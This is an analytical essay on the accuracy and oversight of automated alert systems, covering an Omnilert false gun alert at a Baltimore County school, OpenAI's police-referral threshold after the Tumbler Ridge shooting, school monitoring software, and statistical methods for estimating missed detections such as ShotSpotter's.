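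Much of the review deals with contracts. The department had no written agreement with Axon or Flock on how Flock must protect the Axon reads in its system, and the inspector general could not determine how much of that data Flock could see. A 2023 memorandum let Flock use data from its own service for any purpose. Another memorandum covered 50 cameras that Flock lent after the January 2025 Palisades fire. It had a six-month term and was missing the city attorney's signature. The cameras were still in use when the review came out in July 2026.

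Oversight of the people using the system was also limited. Policy requires periodic audits, but the department's Audit Division has issued one report, in 2022. Another bureau inspects search terms every month but keeps no formal record of the results. Fifteen other California agencies receive the plate data and are not required to audit their own use of it.

Most of these gaps affect privacy more than accuracy. The inspector general recommended halting new cameras and contracts until the public has been heard and the department has reassessed its suppliers. The inspector general also recommended formal agreements with all suppliers, annual audits, and a standard record of every traffic stop that begins with an alert. Of these, the standard record would do the most to reveal false positives. It would be more useful if the form had separate boxes for a misread plate, an out-of-date entry and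 a mistake in the original entry, because a different person has to fix each one.

### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, who was 16, was sitting outside Kenwood High School with three friends after football practice, eating crisps. The school's cameras run software from Omnilert, a Virginia company, that looks for guns. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

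| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety managers and a police representative review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon |

Officers drew their guns on Allen and handcuffed him. They found no weapon.

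Under the school system's procedure, its central safety office validates or cancels each alert and calls the police if the threat is real. Other staff receive the alerts and cancellations only "for awareness". The central office quickly made the right decision, with the police representative taking part. Eleven minutes later, the principal began a separate process for contacting the police, which bypassed that decision.

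The principal may not have known this was against the rules. According to a news story reposted by FOP Lodge 4, a police union branch, she "followed protocol" by telling the school's officer. The school system later said administrators should take concerns to its safety office or its executive director of schools. Public Justice (2025), a legal advocacy group, says she made the call independently. If people still disagree about the procedure afterward, it was probably not clear enough to follow in an emergency.

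### What the state inspector general found

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education reported in November 2025 that the principal had opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. According to The Banner's account of the report, anyone who enlarged the picture on a phone could easily miss the text cancelling the alert. The principal noticed the cancellation only after trying to reach safety staff and talking to police, who said they had already cleared the grounds.

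Fifteen people had received the alert, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The police had also helped to cancel it, yet the precinct still sent officers. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the inspector general's further finding that the school system loses control of an alert once police are involved. The school system can correct its own notification, but not a call that an officer has already passed on.

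Staff told the investigators that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but the school system provided no attendance logs to confirm it. The inspector general recommended that the safety office reconsider how many people get alerts, that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format, and that school executives and police train together twice a year. The school system accepted the recommendations and had already retrained its administrators that month.

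The report found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, not just to the bag. It also found no racial bias, because the software detects objects and does not consider race. That reasoning is incomplete, since face matchers don't take race as an input either and their error rates still differ between groups. Showing that the gun detector treats students equally would require comparing false alerts by group, for similar numbers of students in similar light. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which no test of the software could show.

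*What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports the inspector general's finding that Omnilert's monitoring service removed 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts that went on to the schools between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. For every 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 reached the schools and fewer than four went to the police. Some of the rest were replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so not all were mistakes.

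With those proportions, most alerts will be cancelled, and the cancellation has to work nearly every time. The schools have received thousands of alerts. If staff cancel 3,000 and one in 1,000 still reaches the police as a live threat, officers will respond to three alerts expecting a gun that reviewers have already ruled out.

### The students' lawsuit

Allen and his three friends sued on 17 November 2026 in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County. The defendants are Omnilert, the county, its board of education and individual school and police officials, according to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students. No court has tested the following allegations.

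The complaint alleges that Omnilert's reviewers missed the error before they forwarded the alert, and that the principal then sent the school's officer a screenshot without checking whether the alert was still active. It says that eight officers arrived, several with guns drawn, and forced all four boys to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. One officer commented, "It's the Omnilert," according to the complaint as described in Simpson (2026), *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*. If so, at least one officer at the scene knew the report had come from software, but the complaint places the remark after the searches.

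The software allegedly gave a 90% probability that there was a gun, although fewer than 1% of the alerts that schools received needed the police. A principal who sees "90%" next to an enlarged image has a strong reason to call for help but cannot tell how often such scores are wrong.

The county had a protocol and its safety office followed it, although the students say the county used the system "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (quoted in Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). The students have a stronger argument that the protocol was inadequate, because it relied on every recipient noticing a cancellation and could not stop someone who missed it from making a call.

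They seek damages and an order barring the county from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. Omnilert has maintained that its system worked as designed because it detected a possible threat and sent it to people for review. The company also faces a lawsuit over a gun that its software allegedly missed at a school in Nashville. The police said after the incident that officers "responded appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time". That may be a fair description, but the information was 17 minutes out of date when the officers arrived.

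### Separate checks for separate errors

Each kind of error in these three places looks convincing to a reviewer who checks for one of the others:

| Error | What a reviewer sees | Check that can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Misread plate | A listed number that differs from the one in the photograph | Read the photograph, then the car itself |
| Out-of-date entry | A perfect match | Ask the agency that listed the plate |
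| Incomplete entry | A match on the characters that someone typed in | Compare the full plate and vehicle with the crime report |
| Cancelled alert | A picture that may still look like a gun | Look up the alert's current status |

An alert screen should record these checks separately. A single "confirm" button doesn't show which checks the reviewer made, and an officer who receives a "confirmed" alert may assume that someone has made them all.

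The last check has to come just before someone acts, because an alert can change after the first review. Baltimore County sent its cancellation as another message, which the recipient had to notice. It would be safer to give every alert a reference number and a live status page, and to mark the picture itself as cancelled so that zooming in can't hide the notice. A screenshot would still show the old status, so the dispatcher should ask for the number and look it up before sending anyone, which takes seconds. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law similarly proposes entering cancellations automatically in the dispatch system and telling officers when a call began with an AI alert.

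Sending alerts to fewer people would also help. If each recipient has a 2% chance of missing a cancellation, the chance that at least one person misses it is about 26% with 15 recipients and about 6% with three. But a school can't rely on one person's phone, so the few who receive alerts need deputies. The cancellation must also reach everyone who got the alert, including anyone a recipient forwarded it to.

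One person on each shift should have the authority to call the police based on an alert, and everyone else should take their doubts to that person. In Baltimore County, the safety office formally had this role, but the school's officer and the precinct both accepted the alert from someone else. The rule works only if the officer and the precinct also know who has this authority and ask whether that person has approved the call.

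The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law would also require designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. That rule is sensible for someone who has only the image the reviewers saw, but it must not delay a teacher who sees a gun. The teacher has new evidence and should call the police at once and describe what they saw. The dispatcher can then treat the call as an eyewitness report, whereas the principal at Kenwood was passing on an image that three people had already reviewed.

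## When a reviewed alert should be passed to the police

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT user's account for possible violence. Staff reviewed the account and the company banned it, but nobody told the police. In February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

The dispute since then is about a second threshold, which is how dangerous someone must seem before the people who have reviewed an alert tell the police. Reviewers in Baltimore County only had to decide whether a picture showed a gun, while OpenAI's reviewers had to judge what a stranger might do months later from text that could be a plan, fiction or a burst of anger.

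### What OpenAI has acknowledged and what others allege

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February 2026 that reviewers had considered whether the account broke the usage rules and whether to refer it to the police. The company found a violation but no "credible and imminent planning", which it then required for a referral.

O'Leary also discloses that the attacker had a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after the attacker's name became public. The ban therefore left OpenAI unable to monitor the account it was worried about, and it did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT.

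British Columbia gives a harsher account in a lawsuit against the company. The province alleges that the review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that company leaders refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). No court has tested this allegation. AI CERTs, a training company, summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting that staff argued for days and senior policy staff kept to the referral rule. That fits the allegation, but the lawsuit may draw on the same reporting, so the two accounts may not be independent.

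Both accounts can be true. Reviewers may have wanted to call the police, and managers may have correctly decided that the case did not meet the company's rule. If so, any fault lay in the rule. Outsiders can't judge how close the case came to meeting it, because OpenAI has not published the conversations and refused to give them to the province.

### The new referral rule

In 2025 OpenAI's reviewers could report a user to the police if the user posed an imminent threat to others, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*. The company has since loosened its criteria, so a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI will refer the case. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary writes that OpenAI would refer the banned account if the company discovered it today.

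OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the current process. Software flags a conversation or account, and trained staff read it in context. They can dismiss it, ban the user or escalate the case to a deeper investigation, which assesses the risk using "structured criteria". The company notifies police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It does not publish the criteria, so outsiders cannot check whether two reviewers would reach the same answer.

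Reviewers have good reason not to require a target, a means and a date before passing an alert to the police, because that rule would miss many people who only hint at a plan. In 2002 the US Secret Service and Department of Education published a study of 37 school attacks. Fewer than one attacker in five had threatened the target directly beforehand, but in about four cases out of five somebody else had known the attacker was considering or planning something.

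The word "imminent" is harder to defend. About eight months passed between the ban and the attack, so a reviewer in June 2025 could have been right that nothing was imminent. The new rule keeps the word but no longer requires a stated time, so reviewers have to infer urgency from something else. It would be clearer to ask separately how likely serious violence is at any time and how soon someone must act.

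OpenAI had begun changing the rule before it wrote to the minister. O'Leary dates the work with experts to "several months ago". But a looser rule applies only to new cases unless someone also reviews the old ones, and her letter does not mention rechecking accounts that OpenAI had banned under the stricter rule.

O'Leary also promises to periodically reassess the thresholds OpenAI's software uses to detect possible violence. That could help with accounts the software never flags, but it would not have changed the decision in June 2025, because the software did flag that account. Lower detection thresholds would also give reviewers more to read, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that already cannot keep up.

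### More than 200 referrals

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, or more than two a day. For comparison, governments sent the company 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of the year, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page.

The company said its referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, no breakdown by country or type of threat, and no number of arrests or charges. The company also did not say how many referrals proved justified. Readers therefore can't calculate the precision of the referrals or tell whether the looser rule has increased their number.

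OpenAI linked to two news reports as evidence. One concerns a farmer in Brazil accused of telling ChatGPT over two months that he planned to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. They held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI handed over only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

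If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child's life. The lawyer's objection would still matter, because a sentence that looks like a plan on its own can look like fiction when read with the request that led to it. A referral should include enough of both sides of the conversation for the police to judge for themselves.

It is also hard to tell which referrals were right. If police visit someone and no attack follows, the visit may have prevented one, or the person may never have planned one. An arrest doesn't settle this either, because police can arrest someone for the threat alone. OpenAI could still report how often police found a weapon or preparations for an attack, found someone who needed help, found no cause for concern, or never replied. It has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, but has not committed to publishing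 any of these figures.

### Is there a duty to warn?

American courts do not generally require people to protect a stranger from someone else's violence, but they make exceptions for some relationships. The California Supreme Court established the best-known exception in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient had told his therapist at a university clinic that he intended to kill a woman. The therapist asked the campus police to detain him, but they questioned him and let him go. About two months later, the patient killed her. The court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. California later limited therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim.

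OpenAI can't know hundreds of millions of users as a therapist knows a patient. But the argument for a duty is stronger once its staff have read a particular person's conversations and considered calling the police, because by then the company has already found a danger and only has to act sensibly on it. Even so, a limit like California's would leave out many people who threaten violence without naming anyone.

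British Columbia filed its case in the federal court in San Francisco and announced it on 21 September 2026. The province mainly argues negligence, writing in the filing that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." To win on that point, it would need to show that the police would have acted and that their action would have made a difference months later. The *Tarasoff* killing happened even though the police had been told. The lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI failed to deliver promised safety reforms, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

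Victims and their families have filed similar claims in California. In mid-September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss dozens of them, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. The province replies that the decision not to call the police was made in the United States. If OpenAI wins this argument, the California court will not decide whether the company had a duty to warn.

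The promises in O'Leary's letter, which include direct contacts with Canadian police, are voluntary. Omid (2026), in *BC government suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge mass school shooting*, reports that Attorney General Niki Sharma was still calling for "strong national safeguards" for AI and online platforms when the province announced its lawsuit. A reporting duty would need its own threshold, because without one, companies worried about being sued would have reason to report almost everything.

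### What happens when schools report too much

Schools have more experience with this than AI companies do. Many American districts use software that scans what pupils write in their school accounts for signs of violence, self-harm or abuse. One such product, Gaggle, sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, according to district records reported by the Associated Press in August 2025. School officials judged almost two-thirds of the alerts to be non-issues, including more than 200 that came from homework.

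About 400 alerts were therefore worth some attention, which is a respectable result for software looking for rare problems. But that is a much lower standard than "dangerous", and even by that standard, passing every alert to the police would have meant roughly 800 pointless contacts. Lawrence could sort the alerts easily because its staff knew the pupils and could talk to them, whereas an AI company may have little more than an email address.

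The same reporting describes a case in which police became involved early, after an alert about a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whose classmates had been teasing her about her complexion. In a school chat, she made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. The software flagged it, and police arrested her that same morning. She was strip-searched and spent the night in a cell, and a court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Tennessee requires schools to report any threat of mass violence against a school immediately, so there was little opportunity for anyone to ask what she had meant. Gaggle's chief executive said the product was intended to let adults step in before a problem needed the police, and that the school had not used it that way.

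In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 cases in which the authorities had a child examined under the state's involuntary mental health law. The count doesn't distinguish examinations that may have prevented a suicide from those that may have frightened a child who needed a conversation instead.

School monitoring software has led to police contact with pupils in many districts. In a 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, 44% of teachers in schools with such software said that police had contacted at least one pupil over something it flagged. The survey did not establish how many of those contacts were justified, and a teacher in a large school could answer yes because of a single contact.

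### Why one miss can't set the threshold

Tumbler Ridge suggests that the threshold may have been too high, and there is a strong argument for lowering it. A massacre is vastly worse than an unnecessary visit, and police may be able to find out things a company can't, such as whether the person owns a gun or has worried other people. But a visit from armed officers can itself end badly, and people who fear being reported may stop telling anyone about violent thoughts. Someone could also type threats into another person's account to send the police to that person's home.

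The attack shows that at least one dangerous person fell below the old threshold. It does not show how many harmless people fell below it with them, and the right threshold depends on that number. Suppose one attacker is hidden in a group of users whose conversations look equally worrying. Let p be the chance that any one of them will attack, H the harm of an attack, C the harm of a wrongful referral, and e the chance that a referral prevents the attack. Extending the cost rule to allow for referrals that fail, the company should refer the group when

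p × e × H ≥ (1 − p) × C

If an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful referral, the answer changes with the size of the group:

| Users who look equally worrying | Chance that any one will attack | Refer if police always prevent the attack? | Refer if police prevent one attack in ten? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | Yes | Yes |
| 200 | 0.5% | Yes | No |
| 20,000 | 0.005% | No | No |

Every row has the same attack and the same missed warning. Someone who thinks an attack is 100,000 times as bad as an unnecessary visit would refer even the group of 20,000, provided the police would prevent at least one such attack in five. But 19,999 unnecessary visits would use up officers' time and make them take the next referral less seriously, which would lower e.

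News coverage makes the mistake easier to make, because an attack by a known user becomes an international story, while a pointless police visit to someone who wrote a violent short story usually goes unreported. The Secret Service study has a similar limitation. It covered only attackers, so it can't show how many pupils alarm a friend or teacher but never hurt anyone.

OpenAI's statement that it would now refer the Tumbler Ridge account to the police is weak evidence that the new rule works well, because a rule that referred every user who mentioned a gun would probably have referred that account too. The company could learn much more by applying the old and new rules to a random sample of past escalated cases, counting the extra referrals, and asking reviewers who don't know the outcomes to judge whether those referrals were justified.

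### Help without the police

A company can respond to an alert without calling the police. CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that OpenAI directed suicidal users to helplines and, out of respect for their privacy, did not automatically refer them to the police. OpenAI can notify parents when a teenager with a linked account shows signs of acute distress. Since July 2026 it has also been able to tell them when it deactivates an account for breaking its rules on violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). In April it announced plans to let adults name a trusted contact who could be notified when the adult may need support.

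Under the cost rule, a gentler response justifies a lower threshold because a mistake does less harm. A call from a counsellor might be reasonable even when the probability of violence is far too low to justify a police visit. A gentler response would suit many of the cases reviewers find hardest, where someone is clearly in trouble but may not be dangerous.

Contacting family or support services instead of the police has its own dangers. A parent may ignore the warning, punish the child or be the intended victim. In the Brazilian case, a message to the family could have warned the accused man. Reviewers should consider who might be at risk before choosing whom to contact, and go straight to the police when delay could lead to a death. Referral to counsellors or crisis teams is possible only if they exist where the user lives and will accept referrals from a company abroad.

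### An independent panel

OpenAI has its own interests in these decisions, because it could face lawsuits like British Columbia's if it refers too few people and lose users if it refers too many. An independent panel of people who understand violence, mental health and civil liberties would have less reason to favour either error.

Technology companies already report suspected child sexual abuse material through an intermediary, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which reviews the reports and sends them to law enforcement. OpenAI alone made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, so an outside body can work at a large scale. A panel on violence would have a harder task in one important way, because it would have to predict what someone will do rather than review illegal material that already exists.

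A panel would also let more people read private conversations and could delay an emergency referral by hours. It would work better if OpenAI's staff could call the police at once in urgent cases and the panel reviewed those calls afterwards. The panel could decide less urgent borderline cases itself and check a random sample of the cases that staff chose not to refer. If staff and managers disagreed about a referral, as the province alleges they did in June 2025, either side should be able to send the case to the panel.

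## Finding the events the system missed

A log of alerts lets police look for false positives, but it leaves out the events the system missed. If a network of microphones fails to register a shooting and no neighbour calls the police, the log looks the same as it would on a quiet night.

This imbalance distorts any recall figure that comes from checked alerts. Medical statisticians call the problem verification bias. If doctors perform biopsies only on patients who test positive, they find the test's false positives but few of the cancers it missed, so the test looks more sensitive than it is. For an alert system, let R be the true recall and q the chance that a missed event comes to light in some other way. If police confirm every correct alert, then

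measured recall = R ÷ (R + (1 − R) × q)

Suppose a system detects 60 of 100 shootings, and the police hear about 5 of the other 40. Measured recall is 60 ÷ 65, or 92%, although true recall is 60%. If the police stopped taking reports of misses, measured recall would rise to 100%.

A deployer therefore needs a way to learn about events that does not depend on the alerts. It can plant test events, review a sample of what the system dismissed, compare the alerts with another record, or investigate a failure it already knows about.

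### Planting events

An operator who stages an event knows when and where it happened, and can check whether the system detected it. Police can add volunteers' photographs to a facial recognition watchlist and ask the volunteers to walk past the camera, which would supply the recall figure missing from London's log. If 100 volunteers walk past and the software recognises 82, the true recall is probably between 73% and 88%. Estimating recall to within three percentage points would take about 630 volunteers. Sending the same few people past repeatedly requires fewer volunteers but adds less information, because some faces are consistently harder to match.

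Airports test screeners by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images of bags, a method called threat image projection. This takes little enough work to do all year, but it tests only the screener, because the fake weapon never went through the scanner. Similarly, a school that inserts an image of a gun into its video can test the software and the reviewers but won't discover that a camera points the wrong way. Having someone carry a replica gun through the empty building tests everything from the lens to the alert. This takes staff time, and the police must know about it beforehand in case someone mistakes the test for an attack.

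The result applies only to events like the ones planted, in similar light and at a similar distance.

### Sampling what the system dismissed

A reviewer can also examine a random sample of items that produced no alert. If a sample of n items contains no real event, the highest miss rate p that is still plausible (the 95% upper bound) satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a random sample of 3,000 dismissed items contains no missed events, the upper bound on the share that were missed is about 0.1%, or 1,000 per million dismissed items. The invented border system misses 10 people a day among nearly a million objects that trigger no alert. A sample of 3,000 of those objects would have a 97% chance of including none of the 10. Reviewers would have to examine about 100,000 objects to find one missed person on average, which would take about 280 hours at ten seconds per object.

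Reviewers find more misses per hour if they concentrate on items just below the threshold. Suppose 10,000 of a million dismissed items fall in that range, and a reviewer finds five real events in a random 500 of them. The range then contains about 100 misses, enough to justify reconsidering the threshold. Reviewers still need to sample the other 990,000 items separately, because the classifier's worst mistakes, any real events it scored close to zero, are among them.

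Reviewers miss some events too, especially when real events are rare. If reviewers notice only 70% of real events, the upper bound from 3,000 clean items rises from 0.10% to 0.14%. Sampling also can't find a sound that no microphone picked up, and it requires the operator to keep the material. London's facial recognition system deletes unmatched faces immediately, which protects passers-by but means reviewers can't sample those faces.

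### Comparing alerts with a second record

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The method, called capture–recapture, also works for events. Suppose an alert system caught 80 shootings, emergency calls recorded 50, and 30 appear in both records. The system caught 30 of the 50 shootings that callers reported, so its estimated recall is 60%. The estimated total is

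80 × 50 ÷ 30 ≈ 133

The two records together contain 100 different shootings, so about 33 are in neither.

This calculation assumes independence, meaning that people are as likely to call about a shooting the system missed as about one it detected. That is often untrue, because microphones and neighbours both easily pick up a long burst of fire in an open street, while both may miss a single shot behind a building. Suppose there were 200 shootings, and people called about 30 of the 80 that the system detected but only 20 of the 120 it missed. The two records would look the same as before, but the true recall would be 40%.

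The error can also go the other way, because neighbours who see a police car arriving may decide not to call, which makes the overlap too small and the recall estimate too low. Some evidence suggests that sensors change how often people call. The Pittsburgh City Controller's *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System* (2025) reports that 911 calls fell by 50% from 2014 after the city installed ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that listens for gunfire. In St. Louis they fell by about 30%, according to a study cited in the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department’s Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021). Such a fall biases the recall estimate downward if people cut back mainly on calls about shootings that the sensors detect. If they call half as often about every shooting, the estimate only becomes less precise. Total call numbers can't show which of these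 happened.

Hospital records of gunshot wounds are a useful third source, since an injured person needs treatment whether or not a microphone detected the shot. But they leave out shots that hit nobody. Comparing records takes little work if somebody has kept them properly. In Fayetteville, North Carolina, evaluators could not compare the accuracy of ShotSpotter with that of 911 calls because the data lacked comparable outcomes for incidents reported only by callers, according to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Wilson Center Releases Independent Evaluation of Fayetteville’s ShotSpotter Installation*.

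### The gun at Antioch High School

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville. He killed one student and wounded another before killing himself. The school used Omnilert, the same gun detection software as Baltimore County's schools, but it did not detect his pistol.

The school district and the company both blame the position of the cameras, but their explanations differ. A district spokesman said the gunman was too far away, according to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025). Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, said that the gun was not visible to the cameras and that nothing had malfunctioned, according to Musa's *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*.

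In a later statement, published in WPLN News' *He survived the Antioch High shooting*, the company said the district had chosen to put the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras. It said only one of those was in the cafeteria, and it pointed at a different part of the room. The company also said it understood that the gunman had kept the pistol hidden until the shooting.

The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If the gun was in the picture but too small to recognise, buyers need to know the software's range limit, preferably as a distance for each type of camera. If the gun was outside the picture, the school needed more cameras or a different angle, because better software would not have helped.

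Omnilert points out that the same cafeteria camera later detected guns drawn by police officers. That is good evidence that the camera and software were running. It doesn't show from how far away the system could recognise a pistol, or whether anyone had warned the school that most of its cameras had no gun detection.

For a school, recall has several parts:

recall = share of drawn guns in view of a monitored camera × share of those that the software detects × share of correct detections that reviewers pass on

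If the three rates are 40%, 90% and 95%, overall recall is their product, 34%. A vendor's test usually measures only the second rate. Walking through the Antioch cafeteria with a replica gun before the shooting could have exposed the gap, whichever explanation is right.

An investigation like this can show why the system missed an event, but not how often it misses them. Even a system with 95% recall misses one gun in 20, so a single miss is weak evidence of how often others occur. Recall doesn't measure whether an alert comes in time. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told CNN that attackers usually hide a weapon until shortly before they use it, which leaves little time to step in.

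The district has since put Omnilert on more cameras and added a second detection system, from Evolv, in all its middle and high schools. Antonyous Henin, the student who survived being shot, has sued Omnilert.

### ShotSpotter alerts that police could not confirm

ShotSpotter has a much longer public record than gun detection cameras. Its sensors sit on poles and rooftops, and its software locates a bang by comparing when the sound reached each sensor. An employee of the provider, SoundThinking, then listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police. The company aims to do all this within 60 seconds.

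In its 2021 audit, the Chicago Office of Inspector General studied 50,176 gunshot detection alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police recorded evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 of them, or 9.1% of all alerts and 10.9% of the 41,830 with a recorded outcome. Chicago stopped using the system in September 2024. It has since planned a test of gunshot detection technology and is now changing that plan, according to CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program*.

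The New York City Comptroller's 2024 *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* examined the 940 alerts from June 2023. Police confirmed 122 as shootings, found 47 to be unfounded (firecrackers, for example), and could not determine whether the other 771 were shootings. Police confirmed 16.6% of 75,266 alerts from March 2015 to August 2024, according to a record obtained by Brooklyn Defender Services, a public defence organisation that opposes the system.

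SoundThinking objects to treating the rest as false. In *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood*, the company argues that officers may arrive late or have little time to search, the shooter may have picked up the shell casings, and witnesses may have left. It also regards the recording itself as evidence of gunfire.

The company is right that finding no evidence doesn't prove an alert false. If the undetermined alerts could all be real or all be false, precision has a lower and an upper limit. San Jose, California, published figures that allow the same calculation for a gunshot detector from Flock Safety, reported in *The Mystery of AI Gunshot Detection Accuracy Is Finally Unraveling*:

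| | Confirmed | False | Undetermined | Possible precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, ShotSpotter, June 2023 | 13% | 5% | 82% | 13–95% |
| San Jose, Flock, first four months | 50% | 34% | 16% | 50–66% |
| San Jose, Flock, after recalibration | 81% | 7% | 12% | 81–93% |

New York's range is too wide to be much use to either side. San Jose's police settled most of their alerts, which shows that far better results are possible, although the pilot was small. Recalibration improved the results, but it may also have caused more misses, as stricter settings can, and these figures don't include misses.

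Other evidence narrows the range a little. Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Analysis of the MacArthur Justice Center Study on ShotSpotter in Chicago*, which SoundThinking commissioned, looked at 911 calls reporting that someone had been shot. Only 49% of these calls ended with a code for a gun-related event, so the codes leave out some real shootings. If officers recorded a gun crime at 49% of real shootings, about 22% of Chicago's ShotSpotter alerts were real. If only 0.5% of alerts were false, as SoundThinking says, officers recorded a gun crime at just 11% of real shootings. The actual recording rate may lie between 11% and 49%, because a shot that hits nobody leaves less evidence than one that wounds someone.

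Fireworks are a reason to doubt the company's figure. Brooklyn Defender Services found that New York's alerts roughly tripled around 4 July, and that police could confirm a smaller share of them. Many of the extra alerts were probably fireworks, although people also fire guns to celebrate and busy officers search less carefully.

### Where the 97% comes from

SoundThinking claims 97% accuracy for its system, counting an error only if a police force reports it and the company agrees that it was one. The same limit applies to Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023), which SoundThinking commissioned and which confirmed a figure of 97.63% for 2022, with false positives at 0.36%. Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) also criticise the company's marketing for leaving out errors that nobody reported to it.

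The calculation counts an alert as correct unless someone complains. Critics who call every unconfirmed alert false make the opposite mistake. In New York, officers marked 5% of alerts in June 2023 as unfounded, about 14 times the company's figure of 0.36%.

Edgeworth Economics tested whether poor reporting by clients affected the accuracy figure. Removing the clients that reported the fewest potential errors changed the figure by less than one percentage point, which is evidence that a few careless clients aren't distorting the average. But the test can't detect underreporting by nearly all clients, because it compares them only with one another.

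### What New York's contract counted

New York's contract required SoundThinking to detect at least 90% of outdoor gunfire in the covered area, apart from guns with silencers and very small calibres. If it fell short in a borough in two months of a quarter, it owed the city a credit worth two weeks of fees for that borough. The parties measured performance as

published alerts ÷ (published alerts + missed incidents + false negatives)

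In the contract, a "missed incident" is a confirmed shooting that the system did not detect. A "false negative" is one that it detected but that the software or an employee dismissed as something else. In the rest of this discussion, "miss" means either one.

This formula resembles recall, but its numerator counts every alert, whether or not there was a shooting, so false alerts raise the score. A system that detects 60 shootings and misses 40 scores 60%, but if it also sends 300 false alerts, it scores 360 ÷ 400, or 90%. The company loses money if it misses too many shootings, but not if it sends police to fireworks. The New York City Comptroller's office said in *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025) that this gave the company a significant incentive to report too much. The office returned the renewal contract to the police that February because of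 procedural flaws, not because of the audit.

Manhattan's score depends heavily on the formula used. In 2022 the borough had 1,518 alerts, 156 missed incidents and 57 false negatives, which gave it a score of 88% on the contract's formula. The misses were all confirmed shootings, but most of the alerts probably weren't. Police confirmed 17% to 20% of the city's alerts in the two months of 2022 that the auditors checked. If the same was true in Manhattan, about 260 to 300 of its alerts were confirmed shootings, and the system detected roughly 55% to 59% of all confirmed shootings there. This estimate is rough, and Manhattan was the system's worst borough at the time. By the first half of 2023, all five boroughs scored above 90% on the contract's formula.

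Nobody can work out recall from the 122 confirmed shootings of June 2023 either, although 89 of them also led to 911 calls. New York's police count a 911 call as confirmation of an alert. This inflates the overlap between the two sources, because a shooting that both the sensors and a caller reported entered the list automatically, while one that only the sensors reported needed casings, video or other evidence.

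### Shootings in Chicago without an alert

The best public evidence on ShotSpotter's misses comes from journalists. Type Investigations (2024), working with the newspaper South Side Weekly, compared Chicago's alerts with more than 5,000 outdoor shootings and reckless gun discharges that occurred inside the sensors' coverage area between January 2023 and August 2024. It counted an incident as detected if there was an alert within half a mile and one hour of it.

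By this measure the system detected about 78% of the incidents, compared with the 90% that Chicago's contract required. It detected only 70% of the shootings in which someone was killed or wounded.

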